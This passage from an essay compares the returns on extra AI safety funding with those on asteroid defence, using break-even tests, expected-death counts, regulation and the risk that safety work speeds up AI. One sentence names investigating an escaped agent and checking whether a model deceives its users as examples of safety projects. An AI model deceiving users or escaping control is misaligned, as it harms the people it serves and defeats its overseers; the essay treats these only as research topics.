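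On the sceptics' view of AI risk, the current division of spending could be about right. If doubling AI spending removed 5% of the risk, AI and large asteroids would be getting roughly the right shares, and if it removed only 0.7%, AI would already be getting too much. Someone who shares the sceptics' view can therefore defend the present budgets without believing anything unusual about how much extra spending would reduce the risk.

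Annual budgets may overstate AI safety's funding relative to planetary defence, because a logarithmic curve for research depends on the total spent over the years. Chevalier's generous figure for NASA's spending on planetary defence since 2015 is $3 billion, and donors had given less than $5 billion for AI safety by mid-2026. On those totals, AI safety has had less than 1.7 times as much as planetary defence, and the gap needed at a 1% risk is over 400. Including what companies have spent on AI safety would bring that gap back down.

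If AI deserves more money, the asteroid budget is a poor source of it. Moving all of NASA's $300 million to AI would raise AI spending by only 6% to 15%, and the unfinished telescope is probably worth completing.

### If returns are not logarithmic

Returns from asteroid surveys have fallen faster than the logarithmic curve predicts, which is a reason to be wary of that curve. This doesn't affect the return on the next dollar, which is R t / x on any smooth curve, as long as t describes what a small increase would achieve at today's level of spending. The 5% in the table is an upper limit for asteroids at that level, so the test allows for the easy discoveries having been made.

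The comparison between AI and asteroids at equal spending depends on the shape of the curve. With a steep power curve (n = 2), current spending would be right if, at equal spending, a dollar removed a share of the AI risk only 2.5 to 16 times smaller than the share of the asteroid risk it removed. With a flat curve (n = 0.375), the share would have to be 240 to 340 times smaller. Current budgets are therefore easier to defend if AI safety research is expected to run out of useful work very quickly.

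Counting expected deaths avoids this problem and includes the smaller asteroids that the table omits. A 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people over a decade amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The National Research Council's estimate of the remaining asteroid hazard, 91 deaths a year, comes to 910 over the same decade, and Tan's figures give about 11,400. Even if another $300 million for asteroids could remove all of that hazard at once, which is far more than it could really do, spending the same money on AI would prevent as many expected deaths if it reduced the AI risk by one part in 88,000, or one part in 7,000 on Tan's figures.

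That comparison could still mislead if $300 million were too little to have any effect, like part of the money for the chemical plant's safety system. But the field already receives $2 billion to $5 billion a year, so funders can usually extend existing work instead of starting from nothing.

### Rules and slower development

Companies' incentives may also matter more than money for safety research. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling up AI over five years. That is $1.4 trillion a year, or 280 to 700 times current safety spending. To profit from that investment, the companies have to stay ahead of their competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that AI can't be scaled safely and that companies should stop using their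 computing power to improve their models.

A rule can move more money than a donor can. Raising safety's share of a compute bill the size of Anthropic's from 5% to 14.8% would shift about $2.2 billion a year, more than all donors are likely to give in 2026. But this is still an increase in safety spending, paid for by customers, so the same break-even test applies.

Getting rules passed and enforced also costs money. In one New York primary, according to Molly White, two groups funded by the AI industry spent nearly $10 million. One, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who had campaigned on regulating technology. The other, backed by Anthropic, spent about $3.5 million supporting him. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety campaigners' money was entering other contests too.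 Some of this spending cancels out, so an extra dollar may achieve less than the totals suggest, or may be needed just to match opponents' spending.

Other work on AI rules costs much less. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million to study what countries other than the United States and China can do, including how neutral countries might check that both sides are keeping an agreement. If an AI rule would prevent more harm than research would, projects like this get money first under the marginal rule.

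Slowing down has a downside that no safety budget includes, as Lashkari pointed out. In Gan's model, it also reduces the risk only slightly when society is willing to sacrifice little. With the 11.5% sacrifice, if a regulator can already take compute from customers, also letting it slow the improvement of models lowers the probability of catastrophe from 51% to 50% at best. With a 69% sacrifice, slowing down lowers the probability from 30% to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers couldn't have used the compute freed when the models are finished.

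Research and delay also make each other more valuable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, points out that safety research can continue while a pause stops companies from making their models more capable. Nearly all the benefit of a pause comes from that continued research. In Gan's equations, if safety knowledge didn't grow, a pause would only add months of danger from existing AI. A government that wanted to slow AI down would have more reason to pay for safety research, because the research would have longer to work.

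### Safety work that speeds up AI

Making a model more reliable can also make it more useful, so safety research may bring dangerous AI closer. If a project did more harm than good, its tractability would be negative, and it would not be worth funding however large the estimated risk.

Gan's figures suggest that the loss would usually be smaller than that. At the 14.8% share, moving compute to safety from model improvement removes 25% more hazard than moving it from customers, because it also slows progress. So safety work that advanced AI as much as an equal amount of ordinary development would still keep about three quarters of its benefit. This depends on Gan's assumption that half the danger comes from the steps in ability themselves, however fast companies take them. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that competitors copy a discovery.

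A funder can reduce the chance that safety work speeds up AI by choosing projects carefully. Investigating an escaped agent or checking whether a model deceives its users does little to help build a stronger model, while a general method for making models follow instructions might help a lot. It is also worth spending some money to find out which projects have this side effect. Gan tested how much risk a regulator would add by committing to a policy before learning how safety research works. Under the main assumptions, not knowing whether safety work speeds up AI could add almost 6 percentage points of risk. Learning only that safety research was less productive than expected would not have reduced that added risk.

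### If the probabilities are wrong

We can also run the test by estimating what the money would achieve, then finding the level of AI risk at which spending on AI and on asteroids would do equal good. Suppose another $300 million would remove a thousandth of the AI risk. That would do more good than removing the whole residual asteroid hazard if the AI risk per decade is above about 1 in 9,000 on the National Research Council's figures, or 1 in 700 on Tan's. Jones's 1% is well above both thresholds.

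The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 6,000 per decade, which falls between the two. To know where the next $300 million should go, they would have to settle the disagreement about asteroids or learn more about how much AI safety spending reduces the risk. A forecaster who put the AI risk at one in a million by 2100 could decide without doing either, because the entire AI risk would then be about as large as the residual asteroid hazard, and AI safety spending would have to remove most of it to be the better choice.

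*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* makes the pessimistic case that AI far more capable than humans would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe at anything like the current level of understanding, and that development is heading there by default. Its author therefore funds only work that might delay or prevent such a system, including technical research ambitious enough to apply to one. On that view, much of the $2 billion to $5 billion does almost nothing about the main danger, because it pays for making today's models behave better.

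That makes current spending look less tractable, but the high risk reduces how much the new money has to achieve by even more. At a 20% risk by 2100, AI deserves more money if doubling the total spent on it would remove more than about 1/2,500 of the risk. If nine-tenths of the new money were useless and the other tenth removed 1% of the risk, the doubling would remove about 25 times the required amount. The pessimist's estimate has a much larger effect on which projects deserve the money than on whether AI deserves more, since it rules out most of the projects that are easiest to measure.
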